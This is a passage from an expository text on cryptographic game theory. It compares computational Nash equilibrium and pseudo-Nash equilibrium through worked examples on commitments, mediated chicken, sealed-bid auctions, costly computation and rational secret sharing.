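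If both reports reach the contract simultaneously, following the protocol is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that also holds from every later point in the game. Simultaneous delivery is hard to arrange on a network, so Hubáček and Yeo replace it with encryption and time-lock puzzles, which keep a message unreadable until someone has done a set amount of computing. For this version, they establish only computational variants of their results. This weakening should be harmless with long keys, as long as the payoffs and deposits stay fixed.

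### Payoffs that grow with κ

The bound Rδ is of little use if R grows faster than δ shrinks. In the version of the guessing game mentioned earlier, for example, every correct bit doubles player 2's reward, up to 2^κ. If player 1 plays uniformly, each bit multiplies player 2's reward by 2 or by 1 with equal probability, or by 3/2 on average. The bits are independent, so his expected payoff is (3/2)^κ whatever he guesses. The same holds for player 1's loss if player 2 plays uniformly, so the uniform strategies are again a Nash equilibrium of the ideal game.

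Suppose an attack finds the whole string with probability μ, and player 2 guesses as before when it fails. His gain is

μ × (2^κ − (3/2)^κ),

or about 2^κ × μ when κ is large. A secure commitment guarantees that μ is negligible, and 2^(−κ/2) is negligible. A scheme could have this weakness if it hid the string behind a secret seed of only κ/2 bits, because player 2 could simply guess the seed. His gain would then be about 2^κ × 2^(−κ/2) = 2^(κ/2), which grows without limit.

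| κ | Ideal expected payoff | Chance that the attack succeeds | Gain from the attack | Gain relative to the ideal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,325 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,021 | 31% |
| 40 | 11.1 million | 1 in 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 9.5% |
| 80 | 122 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.9% |

No fixed ε bounds these gains, which grow as κ increases. Computational Nash equilibrium also fails here because it disregards only negligible gains. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium, however, can disregard wins too rare to appear in polynomially many plays.

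The last column is more reassuring because the gain shrinks as a share of what player 2 expects anyway, but this depends on the attack. The share is roughly (4/3)^κ × μ, so it would grow too if μ were 2^(−κ/4), another negligible function.

Dividing all payoffs by 2^κ would not solve the problem. It would put the payoffs between 0 and 1 and make the gain negligible, but player 2's ideal expected payoff would also become negligible, at (3/4)^κ, so by this standard he would have no reason to care whether he played at all. In the paper with the puzzle lists, Halpern and colleagues avoid such scaling problems by keeping payoffs within fixed bounds when they define equilibrium. An analyst who rescales a game has to rescale ε with it, and should base ε on how much money would tempt a player.

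The equilibrium can still hold with some commitments. If the best attack on the scheme with 4^κ pairs is to test them one by one, T attempts succeed with probability T/4^κ and gain about T/2^κ, which is negligible for polynomial T. Both this scheme and the one with the short seed satisfy the usual definition of hiding. For payoffs of this size, the analyst therefore needs to prove that μ is far below 2^−κ, not just that it is negligible.

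### An auction where overbidding pays

Psomas and colleagues also give a more familiar example, the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is optimal because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay. Bidding above that value can only add wins at a loss, and bidding below it can only give up profitable wins.

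In their version, a bidder also gains from learning who values the item most, knowledge that might help in later auctions. The reward is R multiplied by the improvement in the probability of guessing correctly over a blind guess among the other bidders. With five bidders, a blind guess is right with probability 1/4, so a bidder with a 35% chance of guessing correctly expects a reward of 0.1 × R.

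The bidders send their bids to the auctioneer as commitments. The auctioneer shuffles the commitments, publishes the list, and lets each bidder open their bid in private. To prove the price, the auctioneer then publicly opens the commitment on the list that contains the second-highest bid. If the shuffle is perfectly random, the opened commitment's position gives no information about its owner, and truthful bidding is an equilibrium. In the real game, the auctioneer uses a *pseudorandom permutation*, a shuffle computed from a secret key and computationally indistinguishable from a random one.

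Suppose bidders A to E value the item at $100, $80, $70, $60 and $50, and everyone except C bids truthfully. C can deviate as follows:

1. C bids $1,000 and wins.
2. The price is the highest of the other bids, which is A's $100. C loses $30 on an item worth $70 to him, whereas a truthful bid would have lost the auction and cost him nothing.
3. The auctioneer publicly opens the commitment that set the price. It belongs to A, the bidder C wants to identify.
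4. C attacks the shuffle to find out whose commitment was in that position. He names A with probability 1/4 + a, where a is negligible.
5. The improvement is worth R × a, so the deviation pays if R × a is more than $30.

The overbid matters because it makes the auctioneer open A's commitment. After a truthful bid, the auctioneer would open B's instead, and even a complete break of the shuffle would only let C rule out B, raising his chance of guessing correctly from 1/4 to 1/3.

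The required reward is very large if the shuffle is good. With a = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, R has to exceed $31 million. With a = 2⁻⁴⁰, it has to exceed $33 trillion. To keep overbidding profitable for every κ, R would have to grow with κ, but the value of a rival's name does not depend on the length of the auctioneer's key. If R is fixed, the payoffs are bounded, and a long enough key makes overbidding unprofitable.

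Growing payoffs are less artificial in the doubling game, where κ is also the length of the string that player 2 has to guess. An analyst should therefore check whether κ measures anything in the game besides the strength of the cryptography.

Even unlimited computing power would hardly help C in a single auction with five bidders. Five commitments have only 120 possible orders, so anyone could estimate how often the shuffle produces each one by trying many keys. A secure shuffle therefore has to produce them almost equally often. Unlimited computing power could help C more if the auctioneer derived the shuffles of many auctions from one key. C can recognise his own commitment on each list, and each position he sees rules out some keys.

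Faulty software is a more plausible danger than a reward of $33 trillion. If a bug in the shuffle let C name A with probability 0.251 instead of 0.25, any reward above $30,000 would make overbidding profitable. The shuffle would then be insecure, and switching to a different equilibrium concept could not make truthful bidding stable.

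## Using computational Nash equilibrium when payoffs are bounded

In the guessing game with fixed payoffs, player 2 always gains something by attacking the commitment, but with long strings the gain is far too small to matter. The simplest repair is to use an equilibrium concept that ignores such gains. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) needed such a concept in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, where they used a protocol to replace a *mediator*, a trusted third party who privately advises each player what to do.

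### What a mediator adds to the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Hubáček and Yeo use these payoffs (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one player dares and the other swerves. In the third, both choose at random. If the opponent swerves with probability p, swerving earns 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and daring earns 7p. These are equal at p = 2/3, where each player expects 14/3, or about 4.67. Both would do better if they always swerved, but then either could get 7 by daring.

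Now suppose a mediator draws one of four cards at random. Two tell both players to swerve, one tells only player 1 to dare, and one tells only player 2 to dare. Each player hears only their own instruction. A player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7. A player told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so they expect 14/3 from either move and have no reason to disobey. On average, each player gets (6 + 6 + 2 + 7)/4 = 5.25.

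Advice that no player can gain by disobeying is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In this game, no correlated equilibrium gives both players more than 21/4. If the mediator more often told both to swerve, a player told to swerve would prefer to dare. Each player's advice must also stay private, because a player who knew that both had been told to swerve would dare.

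### Drawing the cards by encryption

The players can replace the mediator with *blindable encryption*, which lets anyone add a number to an encrypted message without being able to read it. Dodis and colleagues give several examples, including the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, which encrypts single bits. In a version with small numbers, player 1 publishes 33 and keeps its factors, 3 and 11, secret. To encrypt a 0, anyone can pick a random number r that shares no factor with 33 and take the remainder when r² is divided by 33. To encrypt a 1, they subtract that remainder from 33. With r = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 29. Player 1 decrypts by dividing by 3, which leaves remainder 1 for an encrypted 0 and remainder 2 for an encrypted 1.

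Multiplying a ciphertext by an encryption of 0 gives a new ciphertext for the same bit, and multiplying it by an encryption of 1 flips the bit. If 0 means "swerve" and 1 means "dare", the four cards are the pairs (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The players draw one as follows:

1. Player 1 shuffles the pairs, encrypts every entry separately and sends the list.
2. Player 2 picks a pair, say (29, 4). He multiplies 29 by 25, an encryption of 0, and gets 32, so player 1 will not recognise the pair. He also picks a secret random bit, say 1, and adds it to the second entry by multiplying 4 by 29, which gives 17. He sends back (32, 17).
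3. Player 1 decrypts 32 and gets a 1, so her advice is to dare. She decrypts 17, also gets a 1, and sends it to player 2. She learns nothing from it about his advice, because she does not know which bit he added.
4. Player 2 removes his secret bit and gets a 0, so he swerves.

This works if both players follow the steps, but player 2 could cheat by sending back a fresh encryption of 0 as the first entry. Player 1 would then always swerve, and player 2 could dare. To prevent this, Dodis and colleagues add *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a player show that a step was correct without revealing the secrets used in it. For a list of n pairs, their final protocol takes five messages and about 1.5 × n × κ multiplications of this kind, which comes to 240 for four pairs and κ = 40.

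A player who catches the other cheating still has to choose a move, and cryptography does not determine which one. In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, the victim holds the cheater to the lowest payoff that one player can force on the other. In chicken, the victim does this by daring, which leaves the cheater with at most 2. The same punishment deters player 1 from stopping after she learns her advice but before player 2 learns his. Even if her advice is to swerve, she expects 14/3 by continuing, compared with at most 2 by stopping. If cheating goes undetected with probability μ, the cheater's expected gain is at most (7 − 21/4) × μ, or 1.75μ.

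Dodis and colleagues prove that two polynomial-time players who can talk before a game can use general-purpose secure protocols to obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium. They cannot obtain any other payoffs by talking, so no protocol makes both players swerve every time in Chicken. Hubáček and Yeo use deposits to change the payoffs so that players can keep such an agreement. By their formula, a deposit of 2 per player is enough, because a player gains only 1 by daring.

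### Which gains the definition ignores

Dodis and colleagues call the result a *computational Nash equilibrium*, and Halpern and colleagues define the concept in a similar way for games with several moves. Let M be the polynomial-time programs that the players use, one for each player, and let u_i^κ be player i's expected payoff when the security parameter is κ. M is a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every polynomial-time program M′_i, there is a negligible function ε such that

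u_i^κ(M) ≥ u_i^κ(M′_i, M_−i) − ε(κ)

for every κ. The function ε comes after M′_i in this definition, so each deviation can have its own allowance.

In the envelope game, a program for player 2 could try every possible opening if κ is at most 100 and flip a coin otherwise. It counts as polynomial-time because the searches up to κ = 100 take at most a fixed, though enormous, number of steps. It gains 1 per game up to κ = 100 and nothing after that, so its gain is a negligible function of κ. But other programs can use any other limit, so a single allowance for all of them would have to be at least 1 for every κ, which isn't negligible.

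In the paper with the puzzle lists, Halpern and colleagues require a single negligible allowance for all deviations. The puzzle game has no equilibrium whether the allowance is single or depends on the deviation, because the gains there never become negligible. But the fair coins in the real envelope game are an equilibrium only if the allowance may depend on the deviation. Allowing this has the drawback noted earlier, that the concept guarantees nothing about any particular key length.

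### When the real game represents the ideal one

Checking every polynomial-time deviation directly would be hopeless. In the paper with the envelope game, Halpern and colleagues avoid this with a transfer theorem. They say that a sequence of real games, one for each κ, *represents* a finite ideal game if it meets four conditions. The commitment version of the envelope game, with a perfectly binding commitment, meets them as follows:

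1. **Players.** Both games have the same players.
2. **Moves.** Each sequence of moves in the real game corresponds to one in the ideal game, with the same number of moves and the same player moving each time. A commitment to 0 corresponds to sealing a 0, the correct opening to opening the envelope, and any other string to destroying it. Situations that a player cannot tell apart in the real game must also look alike in the ideal game. The converse need not hold, since commitments to 0 and to 1 are different strings.
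3. **Payoffs.** Corresponding outcomes pay the same.
4. **Strategies.** Each ideal strategy has a polynomial-time version that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, up to a negligible difference, and that can tell which ideal move it is making. If one player deviates from such versions with any polynomial-time program, some ideal strategy for each κ must produce computationally indistinguishable outcomes.

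The last part of condition 4 takes the most work. For player 1, it follows from perfect binding. Each string she might send either contains a definite choice or counts as destroying the envelope, so her program amounts to a mixture of ideal moves. The mixture may vary with κ, for example if she seals 0 when κ is even and 1 when it is odd, so the condition requires an ideal strategy for each κ rather than a single one for all κ.

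For player 2, the ideal counterpart chooses 0 as often as his program does overall, but without looking at a string. As in the earlier simulation argument, a lasting difference between their outcomes would mean the program can tell the two kinds of commitment apart, which the hiding property rules out.

Once a real game represents an ideal one, every Nash equilibrium σ of the ideal game carries over. The proof by contradiction described earlier can also be written as a chain of inequalities for the deviating player's expected payoff u:

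u(deviation) ≤ u(its ideal counterpart) + ε₁(κ) ≤ u(σ) + ε₁(κ) ≤ u(real version of σ) + ε₁(κ) + ε₂(κ)

The first step holds because a polynomial-time test can check whether a particular outcome occurred. Each outcome's probability can therefore differ by at most a negligible amount, and since the payoffs are fixed, so can the expected payoffs. The second step holds because σ is a Nash equilibrium, so no ideal strategy beats it. The third step uses the first part of condition 4. Both ε₁ and ε₂ are negligible, so their sum is too.

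The theorem guarantees that an ideal equilibrium survives in the real game, but the real game can have additional equilibria. Halpern and colleagues change the payoffs of the envelope game so that both players get 1 if their choices match, 0 if they differ, and −1 if player 1 doesn't open the envelope. If both players flip coins in the ideal game, they match half the time. In the real game, player 1 can flip a coin and commit with a key that player 2 already knows. Player 2 reads her choice and always matches it, so both get 1. No strategies in the ideal game produce choices that are random but always match. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the players will choose an equilibrium from the ideal game over a new one.

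### What the theorem costs

The theorem applies to one fixed finite game, so neither its payoffs nor its number of moves can grow with κ. Each new protocol also needs its own proof that the real game represents the ideal one.

The second condition excludes many protocols because it requires real and ideal moves to match one to one. In the reversed commitment scheme described earlier, the string 16 could be a commitment to either 0 or 1, so it does not correspond to a single ideal move. The card-drawing protocol replaces the mediator's one step with five messages. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge both limits and also mention schemes in which it is hard to tell whether a string is a valid commitment.

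Psomas and colleagues criticise computational Nash equilibrium on three grounds. They find its definitions too cumbersome for economists, and suspect that this is why such concepts are not widely used. They note that an ideal game can have a Nash equilibrium even when the real game has no computational one. They also object that the concept is sensitive to huge payoffs from very unlikely events.

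The last two objections have little force when payoffs are bounded. They rely on the guessing game in which every correct bit doubles the reward and on a secret-sharing game, both of which have payoffs that grow like 2^κ. If the reward in the guessing game were capped, the gain from any polynomial-time attack would again be negligible. Psomas and colleagues reply that it is natural for payoffs to depend on κ in a family of games indexed by κ. Such dependence is reasonable for the guessing game, but not for the price of a house or a shipment of steel.

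The first objection is stronger, since few game theorists could construct the required correspondence of moves and strategies. However, the chain of inequalities requires only that the honest protocol reproduce the ideal outcomes and that every deviation have an ideal counterpart with indistinguishable payoffs, not that the moves match one by one. A simulation-based security proof establishes both conditions if it relies only on state-of-the-world assumptions and a polynomial-time observer can compute the payoffs. When payoffs are bounded, an analyst can therefore take such a proof from cryptographers and conclude that the ideal equilibrium becomes a computational Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues' alternative, pseudo-Nash equilibrium, is needed mainly when payoffs are unbounded.

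### Charging players for computation

Computational Nash equilibrium lets players do any polynomial-time computation without reducing their payoff, and rules out anything slower. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, instead count the cost of each computation against the player's payoff. In their opening example, a player sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. In ordinary game theory, the only equilibrium is to answer correctly, however long the number is. When computation has a cost, the player should decline if finding the answer costs more than the extra $1 it earns.

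In their model, each player chooses a program, and payoffs depend on the moves and on the programs' *complexity*, which can mean running time, memory or code length. A player's payoff may also depend on the complexity of the other players' programs, for example if the faster program wins.

If computation lowers a player's payoff, we may not need to ignore small gains. In the guessing game with fixed payoffs, testing T pairs raised player 2's expected payoff by 2T/4^κ. If each test also subtracts c from that payoff, testing lowers it overall whenever c is above 2/4^κ, so player 2 has no reason to test.

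Halpern and Pass also justify ε-Nash equilibrium by counting the effort of switching strategies against a player's payoff. If that effort lowers the payoff by more than ε, a player who could gain at most ε from switching will keep the current strategy. They find this argument especially convincing for cryptographic protocols, because anyone can download the recommended program, while a player who deviates has to write a different one. The argument is weaker if attackers share their code or use the same program in many games.

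But if computing lowers a player's payoff, so does randomising, and a game may then have no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that subtracts 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. As in the printing game described earlier, some fixed move is always better than randomising, but no pair of fixed moves is stable, so the game has no equilibrium.

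The envelope game has the same problem if flipping a coin lowers a player's payoff by, say, 0.001. When player 1 flips a fair coin, player 2 does as well by always choosing 0 and avoids the 0.001 loss. Once he does that, she should always seal 1, and he should then switch to 1. Flipping fair coins is still close to an equilibrium, since a player gains only 0.001 by switching to a fixed choice. If random choices don't lower payoffs, an equilibrium is guaranteed whenever the probabilities in the game are computable, according to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014).

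Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes a definition of secure computation based on this approach. A protocol securely replaces a mediator if, for all payoffs, using the protocol is an equilibrium whenever using the mediator is. The definition covers payoffs that depend on what the other players learn, though it does not mention privacy. Under mild assumptions, it is equivalent to a strict form of zero knowledge called *precise zero knowledge*. Ordinary zero knowledge requires that a player could have computed alone, in polynomial time, whatever they learn from a proof. The precise version requires that they could have done so in about the time they actually spent. The difference matters when computing time reduces payoffs, because if the simulator needs a thousand times as many steps, a player who deviates from the protocol has no equally fast alternative in the game with the mediator.

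To use this approach, an analyst has to know how much running a program reduces a player's payoff, which computational Nash equilibrium does not require. Halpern and Pass assume that players know this reduction for every program and can find the best program without lowering their payoff, though they can add uncertainty about the reductions to the model. An equilibrium that depends on c being above some threshold may also fail when hardware becomes cheaper.

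### Advice that the players cannot read

In the card-drawing protocol, encryption hides each player's advice from the other. Hubáček and Park (2014), in *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, also hide the advice from the player who receives it. This lets players reach *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which each player decides whether to promise to follow the advice before seeing it. A player who refuses gets no advice and must choose a move independently.

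This makes no difference in chicken, because each player has only two moves, but it can help when players have three. Take rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie 1/2 to each player. A mediator picks one of the three moves at random and recommends it to both players. If they follow the advice, each gets 1/2. A player who refuses faces an opponent who is equally likely to make any of the moves, and expects (1 − 1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/6. So both should promise to follow the advice before they see it. A player who saw "rock" before choosing a move would know that the other was about to play rock, and would play paper and get 1. Ordinary correlated equilibria give the players no more than 1/6 each on average in this game.

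Hubáček and Park use encryption, rather than the usual binding contract, to hold players to their promises. In their *blinded game*, the moves are ciphertexts of the original moves. The players run a protocol that gives each of them an encrypted recommendation, and they can submit it without knowing which move it contains. They can also encrypt a move of their own choice, but that is no better than refusing the advice.

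Hubáček and Park prove that every computational coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the extended game with the same payoffs. They also prove that every computational Nash equilibrium of the extended game corresponds to a computational coarse correlated equilibrium of the original. The extended game still needs a weak mediator to turn the ciphertexts into moves, but anyone can verify what the mediator does, and its output does not influence the players' choices.

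With two players, the limit on computing power is essential. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who could decrypt the recommendation would gain 1/2 every time. With four or more players who have private channels between them, Hubáček and Park obtain a similar result even when players have unlimited computing power. Earlier impossibility results show that this requires at least four players.

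## Using pseudo-Nash equilibrium when payoffs are large

In a computational Nash equilibrium, players can gain only a negligible amount by deviating. But if a prize grows like 2^κ, even a negligible chance of winning it can add a lot to the expected payoff, as in the guessing game where every correct bit doubles the reward. Psomas and colleagues introduced *pseudo-Nash equilibrium* for such games in June 2025 and later reworded its formal definition. The concept replaces expected payoffs with the averages players would see if they played the game many times.

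### Comparing averages over many plays

The informal definition in the abstract of their paper would be too strict if taken literally. It requires that any deviation with a higher expected payoff than the equilibrium strategy have payoffs that are computationally indistinguishable from the equilibrium payoffs. In the auction with five bidders, overbidding raises C's expected payoff if the reward for identifying a rival is large enough. But overbidding is easy to distinguish from truthful bidding, because C almost always loses $30 by overbidding and loses nothing by bidding truthfully. Truthful bidding would therefore fail the condition, even though overbidding looks clearly worse.

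The current definition asks which strategy looks better. Let X be a player's payoff from the equilibrium strategy and Y the payoff from a deviation. Play each of them κ^ĉ times, independently, and write X̄ and Ȳ for the two averages. X *dominates* Y if for every constant c ≥ 1 there is a constant ĉ > c such that, for all large enough κ,

Pr[Ȳ ≥ X̄] − Pr[X̄ ≥ Ȳ] < 1/κ^c.

Ties count in both probabilities and cancel out, so the left side measures how much more often the deviation gives a higher payoff than a lower one. A set of strategies is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff under it dominates their payoff from every deviation they could make alone.

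The requirement ĉ > c prevents an analyst from using too few plays. Suppose a deviation loses 1 per play but wins κ¹⁰ with probability 1/κ⁵. In κ² plays, the win would hardly ever occur. But the condition must also hold for c = 5, so the comparison must cover more than κ⁵ plays, enough for the win to occur and raise the average. A win with probability 2^−κ would still hardly ever occur, whatever power of κ the analyst chooses for the number of plays.

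Psomas and colleagues illustrate this with two lotteries. X pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is 1. Y pays 2^(2κ) with probability 2^−κ and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 2^κ, or about 1.1 trillion for κ = 40. If someone plays each lottery 64,000 times (κ³), the average from X will be very close to 1. The average from Y will be 0 unless the prize comes up, which has a probability of at most 64,000/2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 17 million. In general, the chance of seeing the prize in κ^ĉ plays is at most κ^ĉ/2^κ, which is negligible for every ĉ. X therefore dominates Y, although Y has a far higher mean.

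Under this definition, an analyst cannot replace a lottery with its expected value. If Y were a guaranteed payment of 2^κ, it would have the same mean but would beat X every time.

### When the concept agrees with Nash equilibrium

In a fixed game with bounded payoffs, a set of strategies is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues prove this by letting the number of plays grow with κ while keeping the game fixed.

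If one strategy has a higher mean than another, its average over enough plays will almost always be higher. Suppose one strategy wins 1 with probability 51% and loses 1 otherwise, while another wins or loses 1 with equal probability, so their means differ by 0.02. Over 10,000 plays, the better strategy has the higher average about 92% of the time, and over 100,000 plays it falls behind only about 4 times in a million. If the means are equal, each strategy is ahead about equally often, and any remaining imbalance shrinks as the number of plays grows. Choosing ĉ = 2c + 2 brings this imbalance below 1/κ^c, so each payoff dominates the other.

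In a fixed game, pseudo-Nash equilibrium allows no gain from deviating, because even an advantage of one trillionth becomes detectable after enough plays. It can allow a gain only when the payoffs change with κ, since the prize may then become rare faster than the number of plays grows.

Pseudo-Nash equilibrium can also be stricter than computational Nash equilibrium. Suppose a deviation always yields a payoff 2^−κ higher than the equilibrium strategy does. This gain is negligible, so it does not rule out a computational Nash equilibrium. But the deviation has the higher average in every comparison, so the equilibrium payoff does not dominate it and the strategies are not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. This problem could arise if an analyst subtracts a tiny but certain amount from the payoff for running the honest protocol.

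### The transfer theorem, step by step

The proof of the transfer theorem relies on the rule that if payoff X dominates payoff Y, replacing either with a computationally indistinguishable payoff preserves the dominance. This holds even when the replacement changes the expected payoff enormously.

To see why, suppose X dominates Y, and X′ is indistinguishable from X but does not dominate Y. Then for some c and arbitrarily large κ, Y comes out ahead of X′ more often than behind by a margin of at least 1/κ^c. Since X dominates Y, the analyst can choose a number of plays for which Y's margin over X is below 1/κ^(c+1). An observer who receives many payoffs, all from X or all from X′, can average them and compare the result with fresh plays of Y. For κ = 100 and c = 1, Y's margin is at least 0.01 against X′ and below 0.0001 against X. That gives the observer an advantage of about half a percentage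 point in telling X from X′, and in general the advantage shrinks no faster than a power of κ. By a standard result in cryptography, a test that succeeds with many samples can be turned into one that needs only one, so X and X′ are distinguishable, which contradicts the assumption.

Now let σ be a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game, and let s be the same strategies with every ideal device replaced by a secure protocol. The theorem states that s is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the real game. The proof has five steps:

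1. Suppose it is not. Then some player has a polynomial-time deviation d whose payoff the payoff from s does not dominate. In other words, the player's gain from d is visible.
2. Apply the simulator to d. It produces a deviation in the ideal game whose results no polynomial-time observer can tell from those of d. The payoffs are indistinguishable too, because such an observer can compute them from the results.
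3. Replace the payoff from d with the payoff from its simulated version. By the replacement rule, the payoff from s does not dominate this one either.
4. Replace the payoff from s with the payoff from σ, which is also indistinguishable because the honest protocol imitates the ideal device. The payoff from σ still does not dominate the payoff from the simulated deviation.
5. The player therefore has a visible gain in the ideal game, which contradicts the assumption that σ is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

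Unlike the proof for computational Nash equilibrium, the proof for pseudo-Nash equilibrium doesn't compare expected payoffs, so their size doesn't matter. The theorem covers the guessing game with doubling rewards and the auction with a growing reward.

The theorem assumes that the ideal equilibrium is already pseudo-Nash. An ordinary Nash proof establishes this for a fixed ideal game with bounded payoffs, but it may not if the payoffs change with κ. Suppose the only player in a game can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 1, except that it loses 2^(2κ) with probability 2^−κ. The gamble has a mean of roughly 1 − 2^κ, so taking 0 is the only Nash equilibrium. But the gamble averages 1 in almost any comparison, so taking 0 is not pseudo-Nash. The guessing game does not have this problem, because when player 1 picks her string at random, player 2's payoff has the same distribution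 whatever he guesses.

### Heirs who need each other's shares

Psomas and colleagues also apply their concept to an older puzzle about selfish players who have to pool pieces of a secret. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates it with a person who hides a pot of gold and splits its location into shares for the heirs. Suppose three heirs, A, B and C, need all three shares to find the gold, and they send each other their shares at the same moment.

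Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that each player most wants to learn the secret, and next wants as few others as possible to learn it. If B and C both send their shares, A learns the location whether or not she sends hers, but staying silent keeps B and C from learning it. If B or C stays silent, she can't learn the location either way. Silence is therefore never worse for her than sending and sometimes better, which means that sending is *weakly dominated* by silence. The same is true for B and C.

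If any two of the three players can reconstruct the secret, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to send their share, because one missing share makes no difference. But sending is still weakly dominated, since a player would do better by staying silent if only one of the others sent a share. Halpern and Teague therefore require a stronger kind of equilibrium, one that survives repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Each round deletes every strategy that is weakly dominated in the game left by the previous round.

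Adding more rounds of communication does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, because the others have no later round in which to retaliate. The round before it then becomes the last one that matters, so the players send nothing useful there either. This argument, called *backward induction*, continues back to the first round, much as it does for a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. The full proof also has to show that each deletion of strategies leaves enough of them for the next comparison.

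Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a known upper bound on its length can get selfish players to reveal the secret in an equilibrium of this kind. The result extends to protocols for jointly computing any non-constant function and to protocols in which two parties exchange secrets fairly. All the fair-exchange protocols they could find had such an upper bound.

### A protocol without a known last round

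Their solution is to make the last round unpredictable. In the version that Psomas and colleagues analyse, the heirs receive a fresh set of shares for each iteration, so a share from one iteration is useless in another. An iteration has four rounds:

1. Each heir secretly flips a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Each heir also picks a random mask bit, gives the mask to one neighbour, and gives the masked coin to the other.
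2. Each heir adds their own coin to the masked coin they received and passes the result on.
3. Everyone can now work out whether the number of 1s is odd. For example, A has C's mask and receives from B the sum of B's coin and C's masked coin. She removes the mask and adds her own coin, without learning B's or C's coin separately. If the number of 1s is odd, every heir whose coin shows 1 sends their share for this iteration.
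4. The heirs check that the number of shares they received is possible, given their own coins. If it isn't, they stop for good. Otherwise they start again, unless they have the secret.

With probability 1/27, all three coins show 1 and everyone learns the location. With probability 12/27, exactly one coin shows 1, so one heir sends a share that is useless by itself. In the remaining 14/27 of cases, the number of 1s is even and nobody sends anything. The heirs need 27 iterations on average.

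Suppose an heir gets 2^(κ+1) + 2 for learning the location alone, 2^κ if all three learn it, and 1 if nobody does. Should A withhold her share when her coin shows 1 and the total is odd? The other two coins are then either both 1 or both 0, with probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5. If both are 1, she learns the location alone. If both are 0, B and C each expect to receive one share, receive none, and stop for good. By withholding, she therefore expects

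(1/5) × (2^(κ+1) + 2) + (4/5) × 1 = 0.4 × 2^κ + 1.2,

compared with 2^κ if she cooperates until everyone succeeds. For κ = 10, that is about 411 compared with 1,024. Following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, and Halpern and Teague prove that their randomised mechanism also survives the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

Halpern and Teague's solution assumes that messages arrive in exactly one round and that players choose them simultaneously. They believe that no solution exists if message delivery has no upper time limit. They also claimed that two players could not solve the problem, but *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives a two-player protocol. This protocol also works for three or more players and is simpler than the original. Two bargaining parties can use it to exchange secrets without a known last round.

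### Cutting the protocol off

The chance that the heirs still lack the secret after κ iterations is (26/27)^κ, which is negligible, so a designer might want to limit the number of iterations. Psomas and colleagues stop the protocol after about κ iterations, but this limit creates a known last round.

In the last iteration, A has nothing to lose by withholding her share. If all three coins show 1, she gets 2^(κ+1) + 2 instead of 2^κ, and otherwise nobody learns the location whatever she does. Her expected gain over the whole game is

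(26/27)^κ × (1/27) × (2^κ + 2).

This grows roughly like (52/27)^κ, so it eventually exceeds any fixed ε. The cut-off strategy is therefore neither an ε-Nash equilibrium for large κ nor a computational Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the strategy with a longer protocol, but all three heirs switch together in their comparison, and the Nash condition concerns a change by one player. The deviation in the last iteration closes this gap because only one heir changes strategy.

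The cut-off strategy is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. In κ^ĉ plays, the chance that the heirs reach the last iteration at least once is at most κ^ĉ × (26/27)^κ, which is negligible for every ĉ. A player who withholds much earlier does visibly worse.

| κ | Chance of reaching the last iteration | Average number of times in κ² plays | Expected gain from withholding there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22% | 354 | 9 billion |
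| 128 | 0.8% | 131 | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| 256 | 0.006% | 4 | 3 × 10⁷¹ |
| 1,000 | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 4 in 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁸³ |

The table also shows that "negligible" need not mean rare at the sizes people use. Keys of 128 bits are common in practice and, if well designed, hopeless to guess. But with κ = 128, the heirs reach the last iteration about once in 125 games. In κ² = 16,384 games, a player who withholds there would learn the secret alone about five times more than an honest player and would lose nothing by it. That gain disappears as κ grows, but it is visible at κ = 128.

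Stopping after 20κ iterations instead would make the cut-off strategy a computational Nash equilibrium as well, even with payoffs of 2^κ. The chance of getting that far falls to (26/27)^(20κ), or about 0.47^κ, so the gain from withholding shrinks roughly like 0.94^κ. The heirs still need only 27 iterations on average, so the later cut-off adds almost nothing to the expected running time. With fixed payoffs, such as 3 for learning alone, 2 for learning together and 0 otherwise, even the original cut-off gives a computational Nash equilibrium. The example separates the two concepts only because its payoffs grow faster than the chance of reaching the original cut-off shrinks.

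### Rare prizes and rare disasters

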